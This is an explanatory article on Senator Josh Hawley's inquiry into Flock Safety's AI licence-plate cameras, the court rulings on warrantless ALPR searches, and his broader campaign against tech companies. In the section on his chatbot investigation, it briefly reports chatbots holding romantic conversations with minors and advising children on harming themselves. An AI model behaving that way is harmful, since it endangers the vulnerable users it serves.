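# Josh Hawley, the technology companies and the cross-party opposition to Flock's AI cameras

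## Flock's camera network and the law on tracking cars

Flock Safety, which Garrett Langley runs from Atlanta, operates the leading network of automated licence plate readers (ALPRs) in the United States. These cameras photograph passing vehicles, and their software reads the plates and stores the time and place. Police use the records to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles that left the scene of a crime. Opponents call the cameras mass surveillance. By November 2026 more than 80 cities had cancelled ALPR contracts or declined to renew them, according to *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* by the law professor Matthew Tokson (2026).

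The dispute reached the Senate on 26 August, when Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican with a long record of attacking large technology companies, opened an inquiry into Flock. He held a hearing on 23 September and introduced a bill on 30 September. Democrats were pressing the same issue, as were civil-liberties groups, some of which had opposed Flock since 2022. Their case depends on what the cameras record, how far the network reaches, and why American courts have mostly let police search it without asking a judge.

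### One car, one camera

A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia gave a detailed public account of Flock's system in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a lawsuit over the 176 Flock cameras that Norfolk police operate.

When a grey pickup with a roof rack drives through a busy junction, a Flock camera on a pole photographs it, as it does nearly every vehicle heading that way, day and night. Software reads the plate and records what Flock calls a "Vehicle Fingerprint", which includes the make, type and colour, plus distinctive features such as the roof rack or a bumper sticker. The camera uploads the image to encrypted servers, where it stays for a set time.

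If the plate is on a "hotlist", officers get an immediate alert with the date, time and location. Police can build their own lists, for a stolen car or a missing person, and the system also checks official ones. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported in 2022 that Flock ran every plate against state watchlists and the FBI's National Crime Information Center. In 2020, Langley said the company was watching for about 250,000 wanted vehicles and notifying local authorities about 20 times an hour. Flock Safety says that an alert marks a single sighting and that the cameras do not follow anyone continuously.

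Most cars are not on any list, and their records are seen only if someone searches for them. An officer with a username and password can log in from a computer or phone and search by full or partial plate, vehicle features, or both. The officer can also call up everything one camera photographed during a given period. These searches can show where a particular car has been or which cars passed a particular place.

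The officer gives a reason for the search but needs no approval from outside the police. Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *Judge Says Warrantless Flock Search Violated Driver's Fourth Amendment Rights* (Reason, 2026) describes an Oklahoma case in which a deputy typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reason when he knew only that the car had a California plate.

Data sharing turns many local systems into a national one. In a network search, an officer queries other agencies' cameras as well as their own agency's. The technology outlet 404 Media reported that government agencies can choose to contribute their data to a statewide or nationwide pool, while privately owned cameras have more limited sharing options. Norfolk's police could see images from 43 privately owned cameras in the city, as well as their own 176. Since July 2025 a Virginia statute has stopped them from sharing their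 data with police outside the state. Where no such law applies, one query can cover far more cameras. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office looking for a woman who had had an abortion searched 83,000 cameras, as Sanders (2026) recounted in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*.

Flock says its customers decide who sees their data. But according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*, the ACLU found that the company keeps a right to share data even when a police department opts out.

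Finally, the system deletes the record. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the retention period for vehicle records is 30 days in many places. Norfolk cut its period from 30 days to 21 when the Virginia statute took effect. But an officer who downloads a record can keep it long after Flock deletes its copy, and police may keep data that bears on an open investigation.

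### What AI adds

Plate readers have been used in the United States since the late 1990s. Chad Marlow, who leads the ACLU's work on them, told senators that they had spread recently because of venture capital and artificial intelligence. AI was needed, Marlow (2026) argued in *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, because no number of human reviewers could get through tens of billions of scans a month.

AI does some of this work on each photograph as it arrives. Nobody in the Norfolk case disputed that it reads the plates, which it does very accurately, even at night. Recording a car's other features matters more for policing, since a witness who missed the plate may still remember a dark Dodge with a roof rack. But a description fits many cars. Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida woman, spent 13 days in jail because her car was the same model as one in a fatal crash.

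The larger worry is what software can infer from many sightings together. The libertarian Cato Institute, writing about the Norfolk system, said such readers can show a vehicle's speed and direction and reconstruct its past routes. Marlow told the senators that a car passing the same church every Tuesday at eight could identify its driver as a member of Alcoholics Anonymous, and that police could ask an AI to pick out the ten most suspicious vehicles at a political rally. These are a campaigner's hypotheticals. The Norfolk judge limited the ruling to the functions that Norfolk had, and noted that Flock may sell others elsewhere.

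### How big the network is

Senator Josh Hawley wrote in his letter to Langley, which his office published as *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), that the network has over 120,000 cameras in 49 states and scans vehicles more than 20 billion times a month. Hawaii is the only state without a Flock camera, according to Figueroa (2026) in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*. Flock says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to Michigan Public's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

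Marlow divided the 20 billion monthly scans by the population and got about 57 per American, or roughly two a day. That average looks high, because the system matched the full plates of the two Norfolk plaintiffs only two or three times a day, and their cars were among the 5 per cent that the cameras there caught most often. The typical American, children included, probably doesn't pass nearly as many cameras. The national total more likely includes repeat photographs and partial reads, so it is a poor guide to how well the network can trace any one driver.

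The number of cameras is also disputed. Flock puts it at 120,000, a figure it repeated to Axios for *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). On 23 September, the day of Hawley's hearing, the cybersecurity researcher Joshua Michael published a map showing more than 170,000 Flock cameras and about 300,000 connected devices of all kinds. Michael told Smalley that in November 2025 he had found an access token exposed on Flock's website, in effect a key that worked without a login. He used it to get the locations from the company's mapping system. Flock stood by its number. Michael said the company sent him a cease-and-desist letter and told its customers that he was a malicious actor.

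Axios (2026) reported that a public map listed about 140,000 plate readers of every make in September, including more than 4,000 in Harris County, Texas, the most of any county. If Michael is right, Flock alone has more cameras than that map shows for the whole industry. This is possible because the map includes only cameras that somebody has logged. The campaign site Have I Been Flocked cites a police search log that lists 257,806 devices on 25,263 networks, and argues that most or all of the devices are cameras. The log is some evidence, but not proof, that Flock's network is bigger than the advertised figure.

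Michael's count has the advantage of coming from Flock's own system, but it doesn't clearly distinguish plate readers in service from retired readers or other devices. Until the company opens its records, "at least 120,000" is the safe figure.

### Why one sighting needs no warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime therefore generally need a warrant, which a judge or magistrate issues only on probable cause. But they need one only if what they do counts as a "search". To decide that, the Supreme Court has asked since *Katz v. United States* (1967) whether officers intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If they did not, there was no search, and the Fourth Amendment does not require them to have had a good reason for what they did.

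A licence plate easily fails that test, because state law makes drivers display it and anyone on the pavement can read it. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a hidden radio beeper to help them tail a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that a person driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another, but added that "dragnet" practices might one day call for different principles.

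The reservation became important when tracking got cheap. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS device on a car, five justices agreed that such monitoring was a search even though every movement took place in public. They reasoned that before digital technology, following someone for a long time took so many officers and so much money that police rarely tried it, and people reasonably assumed that nobody was logging all their journeys. A month of sightings can therefore be private even if each sighting is not.

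In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied the idea to mobile phones. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the cell towers to which Timothy Carpenter's phone connected, which logged his location about 101 times a day. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such data was a search, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". The majority was especially troubled that the records covered everyone, suspects or not, and that they let police retrace the movements of a person who had interested nobody when the phone company made the record.

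Plate readers share both of those features, but unlike phone records, they record a car's location only where there is a camera, and never inside a building. *Carpenter* also did not restrict ordinary security cameras. Almost every later argument about Flock depends on whether plate readers are more like phone records or ordinary security cameras.

### How judges have ruled on plate readers

For years the police won nearly every time, and how little their searches had found helps explain why. *N.D.Ohio*, a legal blog's entry on the 2025 ruling in *United States v. Sturdivant*, reproduces the judge's list of results from earlier cases: two images in one, three locations in another, and about two dozen snapshots over ten weeks in a third. The judge, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, also sided with the police, but he called the matter "a close and difficult constitutional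 question" and warned that newer technology put warrantless evidence at risk.

The Norfolk challenge was more ambitious because two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, objected to the whole system, although police had never looked up either of their plates. They had a strong precedent in a 2021 ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for their region, against a Baltimore programme. Aircraft had filmed about 90 per cent of the city for some twelve hours a day, and police kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, but the court held that consulting the footage was a search because it let police work out who had gone where.

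On 27 January 2026 the Norfolk judge ruled for the city, relying largely on figures about how much the cameras recorded. The 176 cameras stood in 75 clusters across 66 square miles, leaving nearly all of the road network unmonitored. Phone records had located Carpenter 30 to 50 times as often as the cameras recorded the plaintiffs. On days when the cameras recorded one of their cars more than once, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart, and did not show where a trip had begun or ended. The judge wrote that ALPR surveillance could become too intrusive at some point, but had not yet done so in Norfolk.

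The dispute over the number of cameras therefore matters, because the same reasoning could lead to a different result in a place with many more of them. The plaintiffs appealed, and their lawyers at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) on 13 April. A week later the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed their own brief, which the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* page summarises. No news of a decision had appeared by early December.

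The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had reached the same result in a criminal case in March. Judge Jerry Smith (2026) wrote for the court that using a plate reader is not a search, so no warrant was necessary.

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case in which police investigating a bank robbery had asked Google which phones were near the scene. The government argued that the two hours of data on Okello Chatrie revealed too little to matter, but the Court rejected that argument. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, which Chief Justice John Roberts, Justice Brett Kavanaugh and two liberal colleagues joined, held that Fourth Amendment protection applies even before an intrusion "goes too far". When officers can choose any two hours from an all-encompassing database, taking only a short extract does not reduce their power.

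That weakens any defence of plate readers that depends on how few photographs a particular search returned. But Kagan also gave the other side something to use. She distinguished *Knotts* partly because the surveillance there had stayed on public roads, while a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Flock's cameras stay on public roads and in car parks. *Chatrie* did not decide whether a plate database is all-encompassing enough to count, and lower courts have split on it since:

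- In September Judge Virginia Phillips in California found no search in *United States v. Riley*. Police investigating two kidnappings had queried the cameras of two cities and got four photographs from each. The law professor Orin Kerr, in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), called it the first such ruling after *Chatrie* that he knew of, and he expected *Chatrie* to make courts rethink plate readers.
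- In October Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma went the other way and threw out the evidence in the case of the California plate. The deputy's query had returned a month of location data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". It was the first ruling in the country against a Flock search, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).
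- In late November Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused to follow Hill. A camera gives only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment, he wrote, and a court may not speculate about what Flock will be able to do later.

This conflict is partly about facts. A record of a month's travel across several states tells a police officer far more than eight photographs from two cities, and that difference is largely due to the network search. But there is also a real disagreement, since Lewis considered Hill's reasoning and found it unpersuasive.

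Commentators also disagree about the trend. Jacob Sullum wrote in Reason (2026) in October that courts had almost uniformly sided with the police and that challengers still faced long odds. A month later, Tokson read recent federal and state cases as pointing against warrantless use. The rulings so far mostly support Sullum, but most of them predate *Chatrie*, as does the Fifth Circuit's decision.

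Trial judges' rulings do not bind other trial judges, so the appeals will matter more. Besides the Norfolk case, there is *United States v. Slaybaugh*, an appeal from Lewis's court that the Eleventh Circuit heard on 29 July and had not decided by mid-September. Carr, Thompson and Young (2026) urged the judges to uphold the result for the government in *Brief of Amici Curiae State of Georgia and 15 Other States*. The attorney general of Georgia, Flock's home state, is therefore on the police side.

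### What the Senate can do

Legislators don't have to wait for any of this, because they can set stricter limits than the Constitution does. Virginia already has, and the Norfolk judge thought such guardrails were the best way to experiment with the technology. In the Senate, the Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism took up the question. Hawley chairs it, and Richard Durbin of Illinois is its senior Democrat. The chair can call hearings, invite witnesses and ask companies for documents, as Hawley did in a letter that gave Flock until 8 September to answer. The letter was only a request, though Senate rules also let committees and their subcommittees compel evidence by subpoena. Congress could limit the cameras only by passing a law through both houses.

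## Hawley's campaign against technology companies, 2017 to August 2026

Hawley had been investigating technology companies for almost nine years when he wrote to Flock. He began as attorney general of Missouri, where he could demand records from companies and sue them under the state's consumer-protection and antitrust laws. His complaint about Google and Facebook was similar to his complaint about Flock, that a private company gathers detailed records on millions of people who never agreed to it. Before writing to Flock, he also wrote a book about the power of technology companies, introduced a series of bills and opened several Senate inquiries, often with a Democrat.

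### Google and Facebook in Missouri

On 13 November 2017 Hawley sent Google a civil investigative demand, an attorney general's equivalent of a subpoena. In his announcement, which the blog rturner229 (2017) reposted as *Missouri attorney general announces investigation of Google*, he said he would examine how Google collected and used information about its users. He would also examine whether it took content from competitors' websites and pushed those competitors down its search results. Privacy and monopoly are separate matters in American law, but Hawley investigated them together and has rarely separated them since.

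Hawley next investigated Facebook. In the spring of 2018, news organisations reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained personal data on about 50 million Facebook users. Vanian (2018) reported in *Missouri Attorney General Is Investigating Facebook Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal* that Hawley issued a demand for information on 2 April. It contained about 60 questions, according to The Missouri Times' *AG issues subpoena to Facebook seeking answers on data sharing*, and Hawley said he wanted to know whether Facebook told its users the truth about what it collected.

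Hawley was running for the U.S. Senate at the time, and critics thought his candidacy and the Google inquiry were connected. Manne (2017), in *An ambitious AG, a disgruntled competitor, and the contrived antitrust case*, called the inquiry political opportunism supported by bad economics. The suspicion had some basis, since The Missouri Times' *Schmitt takes on Big Tech with multi-state Google probe* later noted that Hawley's campaign had raised money off his fight with the companies. But an investigation can help a candidate and still be justified, and Hawley kept pursuing the subject after he won.

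Hawley exaggerated his part in August 2018, when he told supporters that he was the only attorney general in America holding the big technology companies to account. Jacobson (2018), in *Is Josh Hawley the only state AG going after tech giants?*, rated this claim "Mostly False". More than 40 attorneys general, including Hawley, had signed a joint letter to Facebook that March. Washington State's Democratic attorney general had sued both Facebook and Google, and Mississippi's had subpoenaed Google in 2015. Jacobson accepted, however, that Hawley's inquiries were potentially broader than those lawsuits, which mostly concerned specific violations.

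Hawley left for the Senate in January 2019. His successor, Eric Schmitt, took Missouri into a joint investigation of Google by attorneys general from 50 states and territories. In October 2020 Missouri became one of eleven states to sue Google alongside the Justice Department, as Schmitt (2020) announced in *Missouri Attorney General Joins Department of Justice Lawsuit Against Google*. The suit accused the company of illegally protecting its monopolies in search and search advertising, which overlaps with one of Hawley's suspicions from 2017. It is hard to say whether Hawley's inquiry helped bring about the suit, because by then federal agencies and nearly every state were also investigating Google.

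### Four bills in seven months

In his first seven months as a senator, Hawley introduced at least four technology bills. Two dealt with personal data, and both had a Democrat's support.

Hawley introduced the first bill in March 2019 with Ed Markey of Massachusetts, who had written the existing law on children's online privacy while in the House. The bill would have required companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal or location data from a child under 13, and the user's own consent at ages 13 to 15 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senators Hawley and Markey Introduce Bipartisan Legislation*, 2019). It would also have banned advertising targeted at children and given families an "eraser button" to delete what a child had made public.

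In May, Hawley introduced the Do Not Track Act, the early bill closest to the dispute over Flock. It would have let anyone tell online companies, with a single click, to collect only the data their services needed to run. The companies could not then have profiled that person or treated them worse for opting out. Hawley's main example was location tracking. A Google official had admitted under oath that the company still recorded users' locations hundreds of times a day after they had turned "location history" off, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Legislation to Give the American People a "Do Not Track" Option* (2019). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology investor, became a cosponsor in June. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and ProPublica's *S.1578* (2019) lists no action after that.

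The other two had no Democratic partner at their launch. One concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley proposed to remove this protection from the largest companies, those with more than 30 million monthly users in the United States, 300 million worldwide or $500 million in annual revenue. To regain it, they would have to pay for an outside audit every two years and prove to a supermajority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by clear and convincing evidence, that their algorithms and their decisions to remove posts were politically neutral. Hawley's office set out these terms in *Senator Hawley Introduces Legislation to Amend Section 230 Immunity for Big Tech* (2019).

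This bill is the best evidence for calling the campaign partisan. At a White House event in July 2019, where President Trump praised the bill, Hawley said the companies' side of the bargain was that "they have to quit discriminating against conservatives", as his office quoted him in *President Trump Praises Sen. Hawley's "Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act"* (2019). New America's *Bill Purporting to End Internet Censorship Would Actually Threaten Free Expression Online* (2019) argued that the bill would lead platforms to censor more. That is plausible, because platforms that can be sued over their users' posts have good reason to delete anything risky. The bill would also have made government appointees the judges of political balance, which is odd for a measure against censorship. It never left committee either.

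The last of the four, the SMART Act, dealt with addictive design. It would have banned infinite scroll, autoplay and the "streaks" that reward people for using Snapchat every day, and it would have let the FTC and the health department ban similar features. Senator Hawley's office said these features remove the natural stopping points where a person might put the phone down (*Sen. Hawley Introduces Legislation to Curb Social Media Addiction*, 2019). Reason magazine mocked him for using federal power against YouTube's autoplay button. None of the four bills became law.

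### The theory behind the bills

In *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, published in May 2021, Hawley explained what connected these complaints. The book's first publisher had cancelled it after the Capitol riot on 6 January, because Hawley had objected to one state's electoral votes during the certification of Joe Biden's victory. He presented the cancellation as proof of his thesis.

The book is about self-government more than technology. In rough summary, Hawley (2021) argues in its preface, *The Book Corporate Monopolies Did Not Want You To Read*, that the founders of the United States believed a republic depended on ordinary working people who were economically independent, because only they could take a real share in governing. The founders distrusted monopoly because it created an aristocracy. In his account, a group of industrialists persuaded the country about a century ago that concentration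 was inevitable and even necessary for progress. Liberty then came to mean making one's own choices in private life, while a professional elite ran everything else. Hawley calls this settlement "corporate liberalism" and considers the technology companies its heirs. He says government helped them grow, mainly through Section 230, and that they now control much of what citizens read and say. On this view, a company can endanger a republic even if its product is free and its customers are happy.

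That conclusion departs from mainstream antitrust practice, which focuses mostly on whether consumers are worse off. Three weeks before publication, Hawley introduced a bill that would have had enforcers consider whether competition survived instead. The bill would also have banned all mergers and acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion, stopped dominant internet firms from buying potential competitors, and made companies that lost federal antitrust cases forfeit all their profits from the illegal conduct, according to his office in *Senator Hawley Introduces The 'Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act'* (2021).

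Axios' *Hawley unveils "trust-busting" plan* (2021) said the plan would not have been out of place on the agenda of Elizabeth Warren or Bernie Sanders, two of the Senate's most left-wing members. But LegiScan's *Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act* (2021) lists Hawley as the only sponsor and referral to the Judiciary Committee as the last action. Emotions were high after 6 January, and a left-wing reviewer for Common Dreams (2021) found Hawley's words on class and aristocracy encouraging until he considered who had written them. Similar views about corporations were not enough to get senators of the two parties onto the same bill.

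Reviewers on the right raised several problems with the theory:

- The Cato Institute objected that a monopolist is a sole seller, while Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon compete with one another in many markets. It also thought his remedies would backfire. Hawley wanted to deny Section 230 protection to services that target advertising using personal data, but the giants can afford lawyers and engineers to adapt to such a rule and their smaller competitors cannot.
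- Hawley's hero is Theodore Roosevelt, whom he casts as the enemy of the trusts, with Woodrow Wilson as the founder of corporate liberalism. Cato's reviewer, drawing on an article in *Wired*, replied that by the election of 1912 it was Roosevelt who accepted big business under government supervision and Wilson who opposed monopoly. Jonathan Askonas, reviewing the book for American Compass, a conservative group sympathetic to Hawley's project, found the same difficulty in Hawley's own work: his 2008 biography had described a Roosevelt who thought large combinations natural.
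- Askonas also doubted that the technology companies dominate politics as the railways and banks once did. He noticed that the book has little to say about powerful firms such as Microsoft and Oracle, and concluded that its real subject is control over information.

The dispute over the word "monopoly" weakens Hawley's argument less than Cato supposed. According to Law & Liberty's *Strong Medicine on Big Tech*, Hawley's deepest worry in the book is that a company can become big enough to control the government. A company could do that while still having competitors. But Hawley then has to show that these companies do control the government, and Askonas's historical comparison counts against him on that point.

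Flock fits only part of the theory. Hawley's letter values the company at $8.3 billion, less than a tenth of the threshold in his merger ban, and he does not accuse it of monopoly. Flock fits better with his idea that companies and government add to each other's power. Police departments pay for Flock's network and gain a way to search it that, as Hawley wrote to Langley, Congress never authorised. Askonas's reading also fits, because Flock controls information.

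### From social media to AI

Hawley turned to artificial intelligence in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT made it a political subject. He was then the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) noted an "unusual alignment" between the two as Hawley circulated five principles for AI legislation.

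Later that year they published a joint framework, a one-page outline that Senator Blumenthal's office released. Under it, companies that made advanced general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent body, which could audit them and make testing before release a condition of a licence. People harmed by an AI system could sue its maker. Consumers would control how AI systems used their personal data, and anyone an AI decided against could ask for a human review. This was a striking amount of regulation for a Republican to propose. Congress never enacted the framework as a whole, though Hawley and Blumenthal turned parts of it into bills.

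They had already introduced one of those parts, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have made clear that AI companies could not use the 1996 law to escape lawsuits over what their generative models produced. On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it. Hawley had argued that the bill would break up what he called the "Big Government, Big Tech cartel", according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023).

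Two days earlier, a coalition outside the Senate had also opposed the bill, writing to the party leaders that it was far too broad and threatened free expression. The technology trade group CCIA published the letter as *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023). The signatories included the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, according to TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User-Generated Content at Risk*. In 2023, then, civil-liberties groups and libertarians were working together against Hawley because they saw his effort to let people sue as a threat to free speech. Their later agreement with him about Flock does not come from a general alliance over technology.

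The sides changed in 2025, when Republican leaders put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that summer's budget bill. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* describes a late compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. The deal collapsed during the voting, and Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the ban. The amendment passed by 99 votes to 1, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The ACLU (2025) had urged senators to vote for the amendment, arguing that the ban would undo state protections against discriminatory AI in housing, credit and jobs.

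Hawley, who opposed the ban, voted with the majority, but so did Cruz. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted the other way. It is hard to judge any one senator by such a one-sided vote, and Blackburn and Cantwell deserve more of the credit than Hawley. The vote showed that many Republicans would not protect AI companies from state regulation, and it left states free to make their own rules while Congress argued.

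Over the rest of 2025 Hawley put his name to a series of AI bills, each with a Democrat:

- **Personal data and copyright (Blumenthal, July).** People could sue AI companies that used their personal data or copyrighted work without permission. It followed a hearing at which Hawley accused the companies of the largest theft of intellectual property in American history, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025).
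- **Risk evaluation (Blumenthal, September).** Developers of advanced AI would have to take part in a federal testing programme before they could put a system on the market, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explained. The tests would look for the potential to be used as a weapon and for the risk that people could lose control of the system. The Energy Department would collect the results to guide later regulation, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.
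- **Product liability (Durbin).** The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that someone harmed by a defective one could sue its maker. Senator Hawley's office compared this to a parent's right to sue over a faulty toy car.
- **Job losses (Warner, November).** Large companies and federal agencies would have to report to the Labor Department how many jobs they had cut because of AI.

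None of the four bills appears to have reached a floor vote. They rely mainly on lawsuits and disclosure, although the risk bill goes further and would give a federal department power over what companies may sell. Through these bills, Hawley worked with Durbin, by 2026 the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, well before either of them took up Flock.

### Letter, hearing, victim, bill

Hawley became chairman of the crime subcommittee in 2025, and his investigations settled into a routine. The inquiry into chatbots is the fullest example.

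In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Hawley wrote to the company, announced an investigation and demanded documents. In September he held a hearing where parents described what chatbots had done to their children. Within days he sent similar demands to Character.AI, Google and other companies, as Breslin (2025) announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*. In October he held a press conference about children whom chatbots had advised on harming or killing themselves, and introduced the GUARD Act.

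The act would ban companies from offering minors AI "companions", meaning chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Every chatbot would have to tell users that it was not human and had no professional qualifications. A company would commit a crime if its chatbot had sexually explicit exchanges with minors or encouraged them to hurt themselves. Blumenthal, Warner, Chris Murphy of Connecticut and the Alabama Republican Katie Britt were the original cosponsors. By December seven more senators had joined, bringing the cosponsors to seven Democrats and four Republicans, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). The Republicans included Mike Lee of Utah, who is usually wary of federal regulation.

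On 30 April 2026 the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act. Parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched from the room, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill still needed votes in the full Senate and then the House.

Sometimes the testimony comes before the inquiry. In March 2026 the mother of an abuse survivor told the subcommittee that, 25 years after the abuse, she still got notices of images of her daughter as a baby, and that Google had told her to contact the webmaster. Hawley then opened an inquiry into Google, which his office announced in *Hawley Opens Investigation into Google*. In July he opened another into Meta's treatment of a whistleblower, which McKinnon (2026) covered in *Hawley Investigates Meta's Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties*.

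The method works because each step makes the next one easier. A letter takes little effort, gets into the news and forces a company to answer or be seen refusing. A hearing puts a sympathetic witness under oath, after which few senators want to defend the company. A bill then gives them something to support. But the method is a poor way to measure a problem. A grieving parent can prove that a terrible thing happened, but not how often it happens or whether the proposed law would have prevented it. Hawley's letter to Flock follows the same pattern, with the Florida woman who spent 13 days in jail as its most sympathetic victim.

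### Prices made for one shopper

The last step in Hawley's campaign before he turned to Flock was a hearing on 4 August 2026 about surveillance pricing, the practice of using a shopper's personal data to set that shopper's price.

Robert Hedges, formerly Visa's chief data officer, explained the process to the subcommittee, and Rev's *Senate Hearing on Surveillance Pricing* has the transcript. A retailer or website first builds a single profile of a person from all the data it can get, including purchases, browsing, location and loyalty-card records. Software then uses the profile to estimate the person's "willingness to pay", the highest price they will accept. Someone who opens many product pages is probably comparing offers and will leave if the price is too high, while someone who needs the item urgently will probably pay more. The estimate then goes into the system that sets prices. Hedges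 wanted companies to get a shopper's explicit consent before using such data for pricing. He thought this would probably end the practice, because nobody would consent.

Hawley called it "spying on people, ripping them off, and taking away jobs". He mentioned jobs because supermarkets are installing digital shelf labels, which they can change instantly without sending staff down the aisle. He also gave several examples. Lyft had quoted 55 riders in Missouri 29 different prices for the same route at the same time. Kroger, a supermarket chain, held a 62-page profile of one customer. A man booking a flight to a funeral had complained online that JetBlue's fare had risen by $230 in a day, and the airline's account had advised him to clear his browser's cookies.

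These examples vary in strength. The Kroger profile proves that the company collects a lot of data, but not that it uses the data to set prices. Lyft's prices clearly differed between riders, but random price tests would produce the same pattern without using any information about them. The JetBlue reply, which Lindsay Owens, head of the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, called a confession, is suggestive, but a customer-service message is weak evidence of how an airline's pricing system works. Hawley's best evidence was a remark by Delta's former president, who was in a position to know the airline's intentions and had said it would have a price for "you, the individual".

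Hawley's office also overstated a figure when it said, in *Hawley Exposes Predatory AI Surveillance Pricing, Consumer Data Harvesting in Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), that surveillance pricing costs the average family an extra $1,200 a year. In the exchange quoted on the same page, Hawley said that price swings could reach that amount for an average family, according to Groundwork's study of a single company, the grocery service Instacart. Owens described what Instacart had done as an experiment, in which more than three-quarters of the items tested had different prices for different shoppers. Some of those shoppers must have paid less than others, so the swing is not the average loss.

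John Zhang, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed at the hearing that there should be limits on how companies collect and use data, but he denied that personalised prices always go up. Hawley answered that the purpose is always to maximise profit, and that the company knows everything about the customer, who knows nothing about the price. Hawley is right about the imbalance, which would be worth correcting even if the average price stayed the same. But the hearing did little to settle whether shoppers as a whole pay more.

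*Senate Judiciary Hearing Reveals Bipartisan Support for Federal Action* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) described the agreement between the parties as substantial and unusual. Durbin said he could not add much to Hawley's presentation and used his time to promote a bill on credit-card fees that he sponsors with a Kansas Republican. Hawley said he would introduce a bipartisan bill "soon" (Hughes, *US Senators to unveil bill to tackle surveillance pricing 'soon'*, 2026). When he opened the Flock inquiry three weeks later, his office presented it as the next step in the same work against AI surveillance.

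### What the campaign has achieved

Critics who call Hawley ineffective can point to his legislative record. His bills of 2019 and 2021 failed, and a fellow Republican stopped the one he brought to the floor in 2023. Some of his bills were never likely to pass, such as those that would ban autoplay or make a federal commission certify political neutrality. Cato's reviewer thought his book offered few workable solutions. Hawley got attention for these ideas, but the companies changed little.

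The GUARD Act drew wider support than Hawley's 2019 technology bills. His two privacy bills that year each attracted a Democrat, and his other two started without one. In 2026 the GUARD Act had eleven cosponsors and unanimous support in committee. Part of the reason is that he chose a narrower target. It is much easier to agree that a chatbot should not encourage a child's suicide than to agree on what political neutrality means. Public opinion had also shifted, though Hawley had little to do with that. The bill had not become law by August 2026.

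The charge of partisanship was fair in 2019 and has become less so. Hawley never dropped his grievance about censorship, and when he asked the Senate to pass his AI bill in 2023, he was still complaining that the companies censor anyone they dislike. But his opponents have increasingly been Republicans and their traditional allies in business. Legis1 noted that the pricing hearing put senators at odds with President Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, complained in *Senate Judiciary Hearing on Data-Driven Pricing Isn't About Fact-Finding* that Hawley had given up fact-finding for left-wing economics. It blamed the American Economic Liberties Project, a progressive group whose lawyer was one of his witnesses, and described data-based pricing as a modern form of the coupon. An industry lobby has its own reasons for saying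 so, but it would hardly accuse a purely partisan Republican of promoting progressive theory.

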